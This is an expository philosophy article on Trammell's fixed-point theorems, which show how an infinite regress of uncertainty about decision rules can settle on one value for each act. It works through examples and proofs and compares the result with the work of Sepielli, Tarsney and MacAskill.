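# Trammell's fixed-point solutions to the regress of normative uncertainty

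## The regress of uncertainty about how to act

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which claims about how one ought to act are true. It differs from uncertainty about facts, though the two often occur together. William MacAskill's 2014 Oxford thesis, *Normative uncertainty*, gives the example of eating meat. We may not know to what extent animals feel pain, which is a factual question. Even if we knew all the facts, we might still be unsure how much an animal's pain should count.

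Metanormativism is the view that what one ought to do depends partly on one's normative uncertainty. It has an obvious problem. Someone who is unsure which theory is right needs a rule for acting on that doubt, may be unsure which rule is right, and then needs a further rule for the new doubt, with no end in sight. Philip Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, proved that under certain conditions this endless series of doubts still fixes one value for each act. (His own name for metanormativism is "uncertaintism".)

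The article appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, volume 198, number 2. The journal's identifier for it includes the year 2019, so it was probably online well before the print issue. Trammell was affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that ran from 2018 to 2025. *All GPI working papers*, which the institute describes as a complete list, includes other papers of his but not this one, possibly because the institute only began posting working papers on its website in September 2019.

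### A coin toss and two decision theories

A decision theory is a set of claims about how to choose without knowing the true state of the world. Trammell imagines someone who gives expected utility theory a 70% chance of being right and Lara Buchak's rival theory a 30% chance. Under expected utility theory, the standard view in economics, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a person can rationally give extra weight to the worse outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula takes the utility of the worse one and adds the possible gain in utility multiplied by r(p), a function of the gain's probability p, instead of by p itself. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, as it is when r(p) = p².

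This person must now choose between 40 units of utility for certain and a fair coin toss that yields 100 or nothing. The toss is worth 50 under expected utility theory, so she should toss. It is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25 under the risk-weighted theory, so she should take the 40.

She could average the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each theory is. That gives 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 = 42.5, so she tosses. But averaging handles uncertainty about theories the way expected utility handles uncertainty about coins, and anyone who doubts that method for coins has some reason to doubt it here. If she uses Buchak's method for her uncertainty about the theories instead, the toss is worth 25 + 0.7² × (50 − 25) = 37.25, so she takes the 40. She is now uncertain how to handle her uncertainty about the theories. If she is still split 70 to 30 between the two methods, she can apply both again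 to these new values. Averaging then gives about 40.9, so she would toss, while Buchak's method gives about 39.8, so she would take the 40.

### The same problem for moral theories

Most of the literature on normative uncertainty is about moral theories, and the best-known rules run into the same problem. One rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good an act is to choose, given the true state of the world or the true moral theory. To apply it, one weights each act's choiceworthiness under each moral theory by one's credence in that theory (one's degree of belief, from 0 to 1), sums the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. A simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory that seems most probable and ignore the others. A third, My Favourite Option, is to choose the act most likely to be permissible, where an act's probability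 of being permissible is the sum of one's credences in the theories that permit it.

These three rules can recommend three different acts. Suppose a woman has inherited money that she promised to her brother. She has 40% credence in a theory that puts keeping the promise first, 35% in utilitarianism, and 25% in a theory of justice centred on the worst off. The last two both favour giving the money to a charity for the very poor. Suppose also that each theory's best act scores 10 and its worst 0, and that splitting the money scores 9 on all three. Under My Favourite Theory, she pays her brother, since 40% is the largest single share of her credence. Under My Favourite Option, she gives the money to the charity, which is the best act according to theories with 60% of her credence. The expected scores are 4 for the brother, 6 for the charity and 9 for the split, so if she maximizes expected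 choiceworthiness she splits the money, even though none of her theories ranks that first.

Philosophers disagree about which rule to use. In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Christian Tarsney lists Gracely and then Gustafsson and Torpman as defenders of My Favourite Theory. His list of those who defend expectational views is longer and includes Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli, and MacAskill and Ord. For My Favourite Option, he mostly cites people who considered and rejected it.

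All three have known weaknesses. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, relays an objection of MacAskill's to My Favourite Theory. Someone with 99% credence in commonsense morality and 1% in classical utilitarianism might be unsure of so many details of commonsense morality, such as exactly how wrong it is to break a promise, that each fully specified version of it gets less than 1%. If each version counts as a separate theory, her "favourite" is utilitarianism, which she almost entirely rejects. My Favourite Option gives a permissive theory's approval as much weight as a demanding theory's, and it is not clear why it should. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale for all the scores, and philosophers have long disputed whether a broken promise and a loss of welfare fit on one. A reasonable person could have some credence in each of the three rules, and she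 would then need a further rule to choose among them.

### Why the regress looks fatal

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli named this the "Guidance Regress Problem" in a 2014 essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. He wanted a morality that people could follow. A rule seems to guide someone only if it deals with the doubts she has, and there is no upper limit to the order of those doubts. If guidance requires certainty at some order and nobody is certain at any order, norms never guide anyone's acts and every choice is a leap of faith.

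The regress is hard to escape by claiming certainty at some high order. Tarsney quotes a later article in which Sepielli remarks that few people are certain about morality, let alone about eighth-order norms. Tarsney finds the same worry as early as Lockhart's 2000 book on moral uncertainty. Trammell quotes, as typical, a passage from the 2017 volume of *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics* in which the possibility of uncertainty at every order makes the whole metanormativist project look pointless.

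### Orders of theory and orders of value

Trammell accepts that uncertainty about how to act may continue at every level, and asks what follows. An act's subjective choiceworthiness is how good it is to choose for someone in one's own position, taking all of one's uncertainty into account. For example, when Trammell injured his back, he did not know whether a doctor would cure it, but he was sure that going to the doctor was the better choice for him and for anyone with the same preferences, beliefs and options.

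Trammell takes this scale to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between acts matter as well as their ranking. Going to a very slightly less competent doctor, for example, is much closer to going to the first doctor than to staying at home. One could object that people just do the highest-ranked act, so the gaps between the other acts carry no information. Trammell replies, among other things, that in moral cases people may not do the best act, and may be more to blame the further they fall short of it. He also acknowledges that his results need cardinality, and he thinks this counts somewhat in favour of assuming it. That last reason should persuade only readers who already believe that the regress has a solution.

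An order-k theory is a rule that assigns each act a value based on the uncertain values at the order below. Order 0 is choiceworthiness, which for the coin toss is 100 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Decision theories are order 1 because they take those uncertain payoffs as input. An order-2 theory takes the decision theories' conflicting results as input, and so on.

The order-k value of an act is the value it would have for someone who knew the true order-k theory but had the same uncertainty below it. If expected utility theory is true, the order-1 value of the toss is 50, because that is what the toss would be worth to someone who knew the theory was true but did not know how the coin would land. Our chooser does not know which theory is true, so she has 70% credence that the order-1 value is 50 and 30% credence that it is 25. If she keeps the same two methods and the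 same credences at every order, the safe option stays at 40 and the possible values of the toss are as follows.

| Order | Value of the toss if averaging is right | Value of the toss if risk-weighting is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 37.25 |
| 3 | 40.93 | 39.82 |
| 4 | 40.59 | 40.36 |

These definitions imply, perhaps surprisingly as Trammell himself says, that a decision theory is not a claim about subjective choiceworthiness. Expected utility theory, for example, is not a view about what one should do, all things considered, though it would be natural to read it that way. He gives a case where that reading fails. Someone has three possible acts and gives each of two decision theories a 50% chance. The first theory ranks act 1 best, act 2 second and act 3 worst, and the second reverses that order. She is also certain of an order-2 theory, which, given her 50–50 split,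 ranks act 2 first, act 3 second and act 1 last.

So she is certain that act 2 is a better choice for her than act 1, but she also gives a 50% chance to a theory that ranks act 1 above act 2. If that theory were a claim about subjective choiceworthiness, she would be giving a 50% chance to something she is sure is false. The theory must therefore be about order-1 value, which is how the acts would compare for someone who knew which decision theory was true.

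This also seems to resolve a related puzzle from The Philosophers' Magazine essay. An adviser recommends rule A, hears that his client doubts it, and then recommends a higher rule that may conflict with it. It is unclear which rule he meant, but he can mean both if they are about values at different orders.

### Earlier ways out

In "Running Risks Morally" (2014), Brian Weatherson responds to the regress by denying that there are norms above the first order. In his view, there is no right or wrong way to respond to normative uncertainty, so no regress arises. This is a strong form of externalism, the view that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about it. Weatherson holds that all true first-order norms bind people in this way.

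This view does stop the regress, but Tarsney illustrates its drawback with an example. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible, and slightly better for the eater than any other diet. Then someone ought to eat it even if good arguments have convinced her that doing so is almost certainly a serious wrong. The view also offers no guidance to a person who wants help with her moral uncertainty, except to do whatever is actually right.

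Sepielli tried two other routes in 2014. In The Philosophers' Magazine he separates conscious uncertainty, which comes with a feeling of directionlessness, from dispositional uncertainty, which he has about any claim he wouldn't bet his life on. He argues that people need a rule only for the conscious kind, which soon runs out, and that this explains why nobody feels trapped in a regress. He concedes that this solves only a psychological problem. A doctor who has doubts about a child's medicine, but prescribes it after coffee gives her a rush of confidence, is no less reckless than one who prescribes it while still in doubt. He concludes that higher-order rules postpone recklessness without eliminating it, though he thinks a reckless leap is better at a higher order than at a lower one.

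His other route is more hopeful. In an article in *Noûs*, he suggested that each step up the regress might permanently eliminate some options. Suppose the available acts are A to Z. Uncertainty about first-order norms might leave A to R in play, and uncertainty about second-order norms might leave only A to G. With finitely many options, the process could end in an answer. He wrote that he had reasons to suspect this was true in general, but left showing it for another occasion.

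The coin toss happens to work the way he hoped. The two methods disagree about whether to toss at the first three orders, but at order 4 both values are above 40, which rules out the safe option. It stays ruled out at every higher order because each method always gives a result between the two values it starts from.

Tarsney doubted in 2017 that this holds in general. He used the phrase "fixed point solutions" for two hypotheses. Under the first, Convergence, there is some finite order from which all the norms a rational person finds possible agree about which options are permissible. Tarsney saw no reason to believe this, since at any order one can describe two norms that conflict, and it is unclear why a rational person could always rule out one of them. The second, Contraction, is Sepielli's idea that the set of possibly permissible options can shrink but never grow. This could be true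 but useless, because if a rational person should give some credence to every logical possibility, then at every order she will have some credence in a norm that permits any given option, and the set will never shrink. Even if it did shrink to a few options, she would need a rule for picking among them, and she could be uncertain about that rule too.

In the dissertation, Tarsney stops the regress at the second order by arguing that one principle binds everyone, whatever they believe about it. This is the enkratic principle, which says roughly that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. He proposed this partly because people with limited time and brainpower can hardly have a duty to work through an infinite hierarchy. Trammell sets that concern aside and considers only an ideal reasoner.

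Sepielli and Tarsney both asked which options survive at higher orders. Trammell asks what value each act ends up with, so he uses "fixed point" in a different sense. An act is at a fixed point when all the theories that someone finds possible at one order give it the same value. She then knows its value at that order, and the next order has no disagreement to resolve. Every higher order repeats the same number, which is the act's subjective choiceworthiness. In the coin case, the safe option is at a fixed point of 40 from the start. The toss doesn't reach a fixed point at any finite order, although the gap between its two possible values keeps shrinking, from 25 to 5.25 to about 1.1 and so on.

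## How the hierarchy settles on one value

In the coin toss, the two possible values of the toss converge on about 40.5. Trammell's first theorem gives general conditions under which this must happen. Suppose someone considers only finitely many decision theories possible, all of them complete and continuous, and accepts both the Dominance Principle and the Analog Principle. Then each act in any finite set of options has exactly one subjective choiceworthiness.

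### What each condition does

The hierarchy settles on one value mainly because of the Dominance Principle. Under this principle, an act's subjective choiceworthiness lies strictly between the lowest and highest values that the theories one believes possible give it, unless these are equal. If a gamble is worth 25 under one theory and 50 under another, it is worth more than 25 and less than 50 to someone who is unsure which theory is right. Anyone who accepts this must also reject any order-2 theory that would value the gamble at exactly 25, because the gamble's order-2 value is what it would be worth to someone who knew the true order-2 theory. The principle does not determine where in that range the value falls, but it excludes some familiar rules, such as the rule that an act is worth its worst possible value.

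"Between 25 and 50" is meaningful only if both numbers are on the same scale. Trammell assumes that subjective choiceworthiness is cardinal, and he takes this to put every theory's numbers on one scale.

With finitely many theories, there is always a lowest value and a highest one, and at the next order the lowest must rise and the highest must fall. With infinitely many theories, this may not happen. For example, an infinite family of cautious theories could be set up so that the nth puts weight 1/n on an act's expected value and the rest on its worst possible value. Each theory obeys the Dominance Principle, but at every order some of their values are arbitrarily close to the worst value, so the bottom of the range never rises. A matching family of bold theories would keep the top from falling.

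A theory is complete if it gives every act a value, whatever the values and probabilities at the order below. Trammell's example of an incomplete theory ranks one act above another only if the first is better in every possible state, and otherwise doesn't rank them. He thinks the true theory is probably complete, because someone who knows the true state knows what each act is worth, and someone who knows the true decision theory should too. This won't persuade anyone who thinks some options can't be compared. But he also requires completeness for a more practical reason, to keep the regress separate from the problem of incomparability.

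A theory is continuous if small changes in the values at the order below produce only small changes in the values it gives. Its values may still change abruptly when probabilities change.

Finally, under the Analog Principle, the true theory is the same at every order. Trammell takes the idea from MacAskill, who argued that how one should respond to doubt about which act is best probably doesn't depend on whether the doubt is empirical or normative, especially since one might not know which it is. If someone accepts the principle, their credence in a given theory is the same at every order, so each step up the hierarchy applies the same calculation to new numbers.

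### The proof

Take one act, and call the lowest and highest values it has at a given order the minimum and the maximum.

1. If the minimum and maximum differ, every theory at the next order gives a value strictly between them. So the minimum rises and the maximum falls.
2. The minimum keeps rising but can never pass the maximum, so it approaches some limit L. For the same reason the maximum approaches a limit H.
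3. Suppose L is less than H. For each order, write down the full list of values, one for each theory and act. All these lists stay within fixed bounds, so infinitely many of them must crowd around some limiting list. In that list, our act's lowest value is L and its highest is H.
4. Now apply the theories to the limiting list. By the Dominance Principle, each gives the act a value above L. As there are finitely many theories, the lowest of these new values is above L by some definite amount.
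5. Some of the actual lists are extremely close to the limiting list. By continuity, applying the theories to one of them gives nearly the same results, so the minimum at the next order is also above L. But the minimum never passes L. So L and H must be equal.

The Analog Principle matters in step 5. Without it, the theories or credences could change from order to order, and the calculation applied to the actual list might differ from the one applied to the limiting list.

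Trammell's printed proof has a small gap here. He picks out some lists that converge and then treats the whole sequence as if it converged. The steps above avoid this problem by using only the minimum of the next list, so the theorem still holds.

*On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* (Lorenz and Lorenz 2008) proves a parallel result in control theory. It studies groups of agents, such as robots trying to meet at one point, that repeatedly adjust their positions in light of one another's. Its theorem concerns rules under which the agents' new positions span a strictly smaller region inside the old one, unless the agents are already together. If we replace agents with theories and positions with values, the Dominance Principle ensures that each step up the hierarchy follows a rule of this kind. The theorem generalizes an earlier one by Krause, in which the agents apply the same continuous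 rule at every step. Krause's setting is essentially Trammell's case for a single act.

Lorenz and Lorenz prove that the agents still converge if the rule switches from step to step, provided all the rules come from a finite set of continuous ones. (The result extends to infinite sets under stricter conditions.) This suggests that the Analog Principle is stronger than Trammell needs. Someone could split her credence 50–50 between two theories at odd orders and 70–30 at even ones, and her values would still converge.

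### A gamble worth one third

In Trammell's example, an act is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent gives half her credence to Expected Choiceworthiness Theory, under which an act's value is its expected choiceworthiness, and half to a cautious rule that averages that expectation with the worst possible value. She has the same credences at every order.

At order 1, the act's expected value is 1/2, and the cautious rule averages 1/2 and 0 to get 1/4. At order 2, these two numbers replace 0 and 1 as the uncertain values. Their expectation is 3/8, and the cautious rule averages 3/8 with the lower value, 1/4, to get 5/16.

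| Order | Value if expectation is right | Value if the cautious rule is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 11/32 | 21/64 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 43/128 | 85/256 | 1/256 |

The gap shrinks fourfold each time, and both columns approach 1/3. We can check this limit because the first value plus twice the second equals 1 in every row. In the limit the two values are equal, so three times that value is 1.

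The hierarchy settles on the value the agent would get by giving the cautious rule's order-1 value a weight of 2/3, even though her credence in the rule is only 1/2. This is below 3/8, the midpoint of the two order-1 values, because the rule applies again at every order. When she is unsure whether to be cautious about the gamble, she also has 50% credence that she should be cautious about that uncertainty, which lowers the value further. The same thing happens in the coin toss, where Buchak's theory has 30% of the credence but gets a weight of about 38%.

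### Whether the same doubts count twice

Harris (2021) argues in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* that this kind of repetition discredits the Analog Principle. He imagines a parliament that has to set a value for each option and meets infinitely many times with the same members. Every risk-seeking member has an equally risk-averse counterpart, except for one extreme risk-seeker. Each session moves the values slightly in the extremist's direction, until the parliament is in effect a dictatorship. Harris considers this double counting, because the members learn nothing between sessions and just apply the same opinions again.

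Trammell supports this with a theorem. If all of someone's theories cancel out except one that is more cautious (or bolder) than expectation, an act's final value is supposed to be the value that theory gives it at order 1. The example above is a counterexample. Nothing cancels out the cautious rule, so by the theorem the gamble should end up at 1/4, but it ends up at 1/3. The proof mistakenly assumes that the lowest value is the same at every order. Under the Dominance Principle, the lowest value has to rise, and here it goes from 1/4 to 5/16 to 21/64.

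Harris also argues that a tiny shift in credence can push someone all the way to an extreme, but this doesn't happen with the cautious rule either. If the agent had 1% credence in that rule and 99% in expectation, the rule's final weight would be slightly under 2%, and the gamble would be worth about 0.495. In general, a credence of p in the cautious rule becomes a weight of 2p/(1 + p), which is never more than double p. Harris's conclusion holds for rules based only on the best or worst possible value, but the Dominance Principle excludes them.

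The remaining objection is that the weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Whether this is double counting depends on what the agent believes. If she is 50% confident that caution is the right response to every kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty about theories, then the extra weight follows from her view. If her confidence in caution comes only from thinking about coins and lotteries, she has little reason to hold the same credence at order 20, and she should doubt the Analog Principle.

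The Analog Principle also fits awkwardly with the definition of order-k value, which refers to someone who knows the true theory at one order but is unsure about lower ones. Anyone who accepted the principle could infer the true order-1 theory from the order-2 theory, so she could not be in that position. Trammell argues that correlations between one's beliefs at different orders make no difference, because a theory's output depends only on the values and probabilities at the order below. The mathematics therefore still works, but the imagined person who knows the true theory at only one order can't be taken too literally.

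### Ties that no finite order reveals

Suppose the agent can have a guaranteed 1/3 instead of the gamble. The two acts are then exactly equal in subjective choiceworthiness, but she will never find this out by working up the orders. At every finite order, the gamble is worth slightly more than 1/3 by expectation and slightly less by the cautious rule, so one theory always favours the gamble and another favours the guaranteed 1/3.

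At order 3, the gamble still beats a sure 0.34 if expectation is right, because it is worth 11/32, or about 0.344. At order 4 its higher value drops to about 0.336, so every theory from there on favours the sure thing. Smaller differences take more orders to settle, but ten are enough even when the sure alternative is better than the gamble by only one millionth.

Trammell takes the tie to show that a solution to the regress need not take either form that Sepielli and Tarsney had in mind. The theories never agree at any finite order on what is permissible, and no option is ever ruled out. Ruling one out here would be a mistake, since both acts are equally good.

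Even so, Trammell argues that no question about what to do takes forever to answer. The value of each act follows logically from the agent's finite choice problem. Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic is complete, which here means that whatever follows from a set of first-order axioms has a finite proof from them (the word has a different meaning for decision theories). So there must be a finite proof of the act's value. The check that the first column plus twice the second equals 1 is a proof of this kind.

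The argument assumes that some set of first-order axioms about the agent's theories and the numbers they involve is enough to settle the value, but this is not guaranteed. The value is a limit over all the finite orders, and Gödel also proved that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate settles every question about the finite numbers. This result can be used to build a counterexample in which the cautious rule puts a weight of 1/2 on the worst case if a certain computer program runs forever, and very slightly more if the program ever stops, with a smaller excess the later it stops. This theory is complete and continuous, and it obeys the Dominance Principle. For any such list of axioms strong enough to describe the problem, some programs run forever although the axioms can't prove that they do. With one of those programs, the gamble is worth exactly 1/3, but the axioms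 can't prove it.

Nobody believes a theory like this, so the problem has little practical effect. If two acts differ in value, their ranges must separate at some finite order, and anyone who can calculate the values will eventually see which act is better. Only exact ties might have no proof.

### Orders beyond the finite ones

Without continuity or the Analog Principle, the range of values may never narrow to a single value. Suppose again that an act is worth 0 or 1, and that the agent considers both a cautious theory and a bold theory possible at every order. If the range at the order below is wider than 1/2, the cautious theory assigns the act the lowest value in that range plus a quarter of the amount by which its width exceeds 1/2, while the bold theory assigns the highest value minus the same amount. If the range is 1/2 or narrower, both theories assign its midpoint.

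The range starts at [0, 1] and narrows to [1/8, 7/8], then [3/16, 13/16], then [7/32, 25/32]. It keeps narrowing towards [1/4, 3/4] but never reaches it, so the midpoint clause never applies. Every condition of the first theorem holds except continuity, which fails because the two theories' values jump to the midpoint when the width reaches 1/2.

Continuous theories that change from order to order can produce exactly the same numbers. The cautious theory could add 1/8 of the range at order 1, 1/12 at order 2, 1/20 at order 3 and so on, with the bold theory subtracting the same amounts. The Analog Principle fails in that case. Lorenz and Lorenz give a similar example with two agents who start at 0 and 1. Each moves towards the other by 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64 and so on, and they never get closer than 1/3 and 2/3.

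An agent who is stuck like this still knows that she should choose the act over a sure 0.2, and that she should choose a sure 0.8 over the act. But she can't tell from the finite orders whether to prefer a sure 0.6 to the act.

Trammell extends the hierarchy beyond the finite orders. When the range doesn't shrink to a single value, one person could claim that the act's value is the midpoint of the two limits, which here is 1/2, and another could claim that it is 3/8. These are theories about how to respond to all the finite orders taken together, so they belong to a further order that comes after every finite one. Mathematicians call this position ω. It is the first of the transfinite ordinals, which continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on without end. No order comes immediately before ω, so Trammell changes his definition to let a theory take into account the values at all lower orders.

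Trammell's second theorem assumes only the Dominance Principle and that, at every order, there are finitely many possible theories, all of them complete. Under these assumptions, each act in any finite set again has exactly one subjective choiceworthiness.

Trammell assumes, for contradiction, that the minimum and maximum approach different limits even when all the transfinite orders are included. There is then an endless sequence of orders at which the minimum gets ever closer to its limit. Because the ordinals never run out, some order lies beyond all of these. Trammell says that every theory at that order must give a value above that limit, which is a contradiction.

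Trammell's argument skips a step here if the Dominance Principle applies order by order, as he defines it. In the example, the minimum is below 1/4 at every finite order, so a theory at order ω could value the act at exactly 1/4 without breaking the principle at any of them. But then 1/4 is one of the values at order ω, and if another theory gives a higher value there, every value at order ω + 1 must be above 1/4. The contradiction therefore arises one order later than Trammell says, and the theorem still holds.

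The process also can't go on through all the ordinals. As long as the values differ, the minimum jumps at every step, and each jump passes over a fraction that no other jump does. The fractions are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are far more ordinals. So the range must shrink to a single value at some order with only countably many orders below it.

The second theorem is more general than the first, but less useful for deciding what to do. Under the first, an agent who knows her credences in a few decision theories can calculate an act's value as precisely as she likes. Under the second, that value may depend on her credences in theories at order ω and above, which her beliefs about the finite orders don't determine. In the example, her choice between the act and a sure 0.6 depends entirely on those credences.

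## How the result relates to MacAskill's theory of moral uncertainty

Trammell's theorems assume that every theory's values lie on one scale. MacAskill treats it as an open question whether moral theories share a scale, and the method he recommends depends on the answer.

### Two starting points

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) take moral theories as given and ask what information each one provides. Some theories only rank acts, while others are cardinal. Two cardinal theories have comparable units if it makes sense to say that the gap between two acts is, for example, three times as large under one theory as under the other. They have comparable levels if it makes sense to say that an act is better under one theory than under the other.

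The book recommends maximizing expected choiceworthiness when the theories are cardinal and their units are comparable. For theories that only rank acts, it recommends a method from voting theory. For cardinal theories with no common unit, it recommends rescaling them so that their values have the same variance, a measure of spread.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness doesn't require comparable levels. If we add 100 to every score under one theory, the expected score of every act rises by the same amount, so the best act stays the same. But the Dominance Principle does require comparable levels. Suppose a gamble is worth 25 under one theory and 50 under another, so that its value must lie between 25 and 50. If we could freely add 100 to the first theory's scores, its value would have to lie between 50 and 125 instead. Trammell therefore needs more comparability than MacAskill's rule does.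 Equalizing variances wouldn't provide it, because that sets a common unit but no common zero.

Trammell gets both kinds of comparability by starting with a single cardinal scale of subjective choiceworthiness. Every theory's values are on that scale because each value is the subjective choiceworthiness an act would have for someone who knew the theory was true.

His main example supports less than this. In it, one person compares three acts, which are seeing a good doctor, seeing a slightly worse doctor and staying at home. Comparing expected utility theory with Buchak's involves two imagined people, each of whom knows that a different theory is true. Each could have a cardinal scale even if there were no fact about how the two scales compare. Sceptics about comparing theories reject the further assumption that everyone's scale is the same.

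Trammell also gives three replies to the objection that only the ranking of acts matters. The first is the point that people are more to blame the further they fall short of the best act. The second is that the gap between two acts might reflect how likely the worse one is to turn out better on further reflection. Both again concern a single person. The third is that our models are simpler if we treat quantities as cardinal even where we can't test whether they are, as we do for the temperature of a cold, distant star. This reply could support a shared scale, but only for someone who already thinks choiceworthiness is a real quantity like temperature.

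MacAskill and colleagues think that acts have absolute degrees of choiceworthiness, and their argument may be the best support for Trammell's assumption. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. Many philosophers find it intuitive that objects have absolute masses, so everything in the universe could have been twice as massive without changing any of the ratios. Likewise, two moral theories could agree on every ratio of choiceworthiness while everything matters twice as much under one as under the other. If choiceworthiness is absolute in this sense, both its units and its levels are comparable across theories, although their book relies only on units.

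In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and MacAskill list some objections to this view. Choiceworthiness numbers might just be a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks risky options. It is also unclear what evidence could favour one theory over another if the two rank everything identically and differ only in how much everything matters.

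### A value for each act, or only a best act

Expected Choiceworthiness Theory, the order-1 theory in Trammell's examples, resembles MacAskill's rule but makes a stronger claim. In the case of the woman with the inheritance, MacAskill's rule only identifies splitting the money as the best act. Expected Choiceworthiness Theory also gives each act an exact value for someone who knows the theory is true: 4 for paying her brother, 6 for giving to the charity and 9 for splitting the money.

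The next order takes those numbers as input, so a rule that only picks out the best act can't be used in Trammell's hierarchy. This matters for someone torn between maximizing expected choiceworthiness, My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option. She could try to turn the last two into scoring rules. My Favourite Theory would give each act its value under the most probable theory, but that is often the highest or lowest value available, which the Dominance Principle forbids. My Favourite Option would score acts by their probability of being permissible, which isn't an amount of choiceworthiness. The theorems therefore don't cover doubt about these three rules, though this is the most familiar form of the regress in ethics.

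### A verdict that flips for ever

MacAskill's 2014 thesis ends its discussion of decision theories with a case in which the hierarchy never settles. Trammell restates it with two acts and two states. The agent has 18/23 credence in Expected Choiceworthiness Theory and 5/23 in what Trammell calls Square Root Theory, and these credences are the same at every order. Under Square Root Theory, an act's value is the probability-weighted average of the square roots of its lead over the worst available act in each state.

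| | Probability | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 18/23 | 0 | 1 |
| State 2 | 5/23 | 4 | 0 |
| Expected Choiceworthiness Theory, order 1 | 18/23 | 20/23 | 18/23 |
| Square Root Theory, order 1 | 5/23 | 10/23 | 18/23 |
| Expected Choiceworthiness Theory, reset | 18/23 | 1 | 0 |
| Square Root Theory, reset | 5/23 | 0 | 4 |

In MacAskill's theory, the agent can compare units of value across theories, but not levels. She may therefore add any constant to each theory's values and multiply all the values by a common factor. If she subtracts 18/23 from both values under Expected Choiceworthiness Theory and 10/23 from both under Square Root Theory, then multiplies everything by 23/2, she gets the last two rows, which are the original numbers with the acts swapped. Under Expected Choiceworthiness Theory, act 1 is therefore better at order 1, act 2 at order 2, act 1 again at order 3,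 and so on forever.

Trammell replies that she may not reset the scale between orders. If she learned that she was in state 2, act 1 would be worth 4 to her. If she learned that Expected Choiceworthiness Theory was true, but not which state she was in, act 1 would be worth 20/23. Both numbers are amounts of subjective choiceworthiness, so she can change the scale only for all such amounts at once.

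He adds that Square Root Theory is incoherent as stated, because its results depend on the units. Act 1 is worth 20/23 under Expected Choiceworthiness Theory and 10/23 under Square Root Theory. (One sentence in the published article swaps these figures.) If we divide all the payoffs by 4, act 1's payoff is 0 or 1, and the act is worth 5/23 under both theories. Whether the two theories give act 1 the same value shouldn't depend on the units. Trammell concludes that acceptable theories must give equivalent results on every scale, as Buchak's theory and the cautious rule from the gamble example do.

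The reply works, mainly because resetting the numbers hides how quickly the disagreement shrinks. In the original table, the better act leads by 1 in one state and by 4 in the other. At order 1, the leads are only 2/23 and 8/23. Suppose the agent resets the numbers for each calculation but converts the results back to the original units. The verdicts still flip at every order, but the leads shrink by a factor of 11.5 each time, so the acts approach a tie.

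Square Root Theory also violates the Dominance Principle for a more basic reason than its dependence on units. If one act is certain to be worth 4 and the alternative is certain to be worth 0, the theory assigns the first act a value of 2 instead of 4. The case is therefore not a counterexample to Trammell's theorem.

A revised version of the theory can meet all of his conditions and still keep the idea that gains matter less the larger they are. It values each act by taking the act's lowest possible value as a baseline, averaging the square roots of its possible gains over that baseline, squaring the average, and adding the result to the baseline. At order 1, this version still favours act 2, while Expected Choiceworthiness Theory favours act 1. From order 2 onwards, both favour act 2, which ends up worth about 0.74, against about 0.69 for act 1.

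Trammell's requirement that theories be independent of scale seems stronger than he needs. Someone might think that people should be more cautious when more is at stake, with the stakes measured in human lives. That view depends on a unit, but it is coherent because it specifies the unit. Such a theory can be complete, continuous and consistent with the Dominance Principle, so the first theorem can still apply, provided the unit stays the same at every order.

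### MacAskill's own answers to the regress

In the thesis, MacAskill understands the regress as the objection that it is arbitrary to take account of uncertainty about decision theories but not uncertainty about how to handle that uncertainty. He replies that ordinary decision theory would be just as arbitrary, since it takes account of uncertainty about the world but not about decision theories. He also thinks people can often stop the regress in a principled place, because at some order all the theories they find possible recommend the same act. In cases like the one above, where this never happens, he says there is no fact about which act is most rational, although there may be facts about which acts are not. He finds this no more troubling than the gaps in ranking that arise if some values are incommensurable.

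This position also weakens Trammell's suggestion that cardinality gains credibility from solving the regress. If it is acceptable for some choices to have no most rational answer, the lack of a general solution is not a problem, and there is no reason to accept cardinality, a contested assumption, to avoid it.

By 2020 MacAskill had changed his answer. He and his colleagues argue that even if someone could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at all levels at once. They doubt that a human being could be, since it is hard even to work out what uncertainty at the fourth level means. They sketch a rule under which a person follows the theory at the lowest level where she has no doubts, and a level she has never considered counts as one where she has none. They admit that this rule doesn't cover someone who is uncertain at every level, and they set that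 case aside.

Oddly, this rule can change a person's instructions just because she thinks about one more level. The appeal to human limits is also weaker than it looks, because under the Analog Principle one set of credences covers every order. Someone with 70% credence in one theory and 30% in another is therefore uncertain at every order without having to think about each. Trammell's first theorem gives such a person an answer in the case that the book leaves open.

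The book's discussion of the regress doesn't mention Trammell, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does. The entry calls his assumptions "moderately strong" and says that the regress may be less of a problem if people often satisfy them, or if rationality requires them to. It summarizes the result as convergence in how the theories rank the options, but Trammell proves convergence of values. Under the first theorem, the rankings of acts that differ in value also converge, but the rankings may never agree if two acts are exactly tied.

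### What the theorems require of moral theories

Trammell applies the theorems to moral uncertainty by replacing the possible states of the world with the possible moral theories. An act's order-0 value is then its choiceworthiness if a given moral theory is true, and the higher orders work as before. The theorems apply only if the agent considers finitely many moral theories possible. The theories must also be complete, cardinal and comparable, or she must at least know how to put them on one scale.

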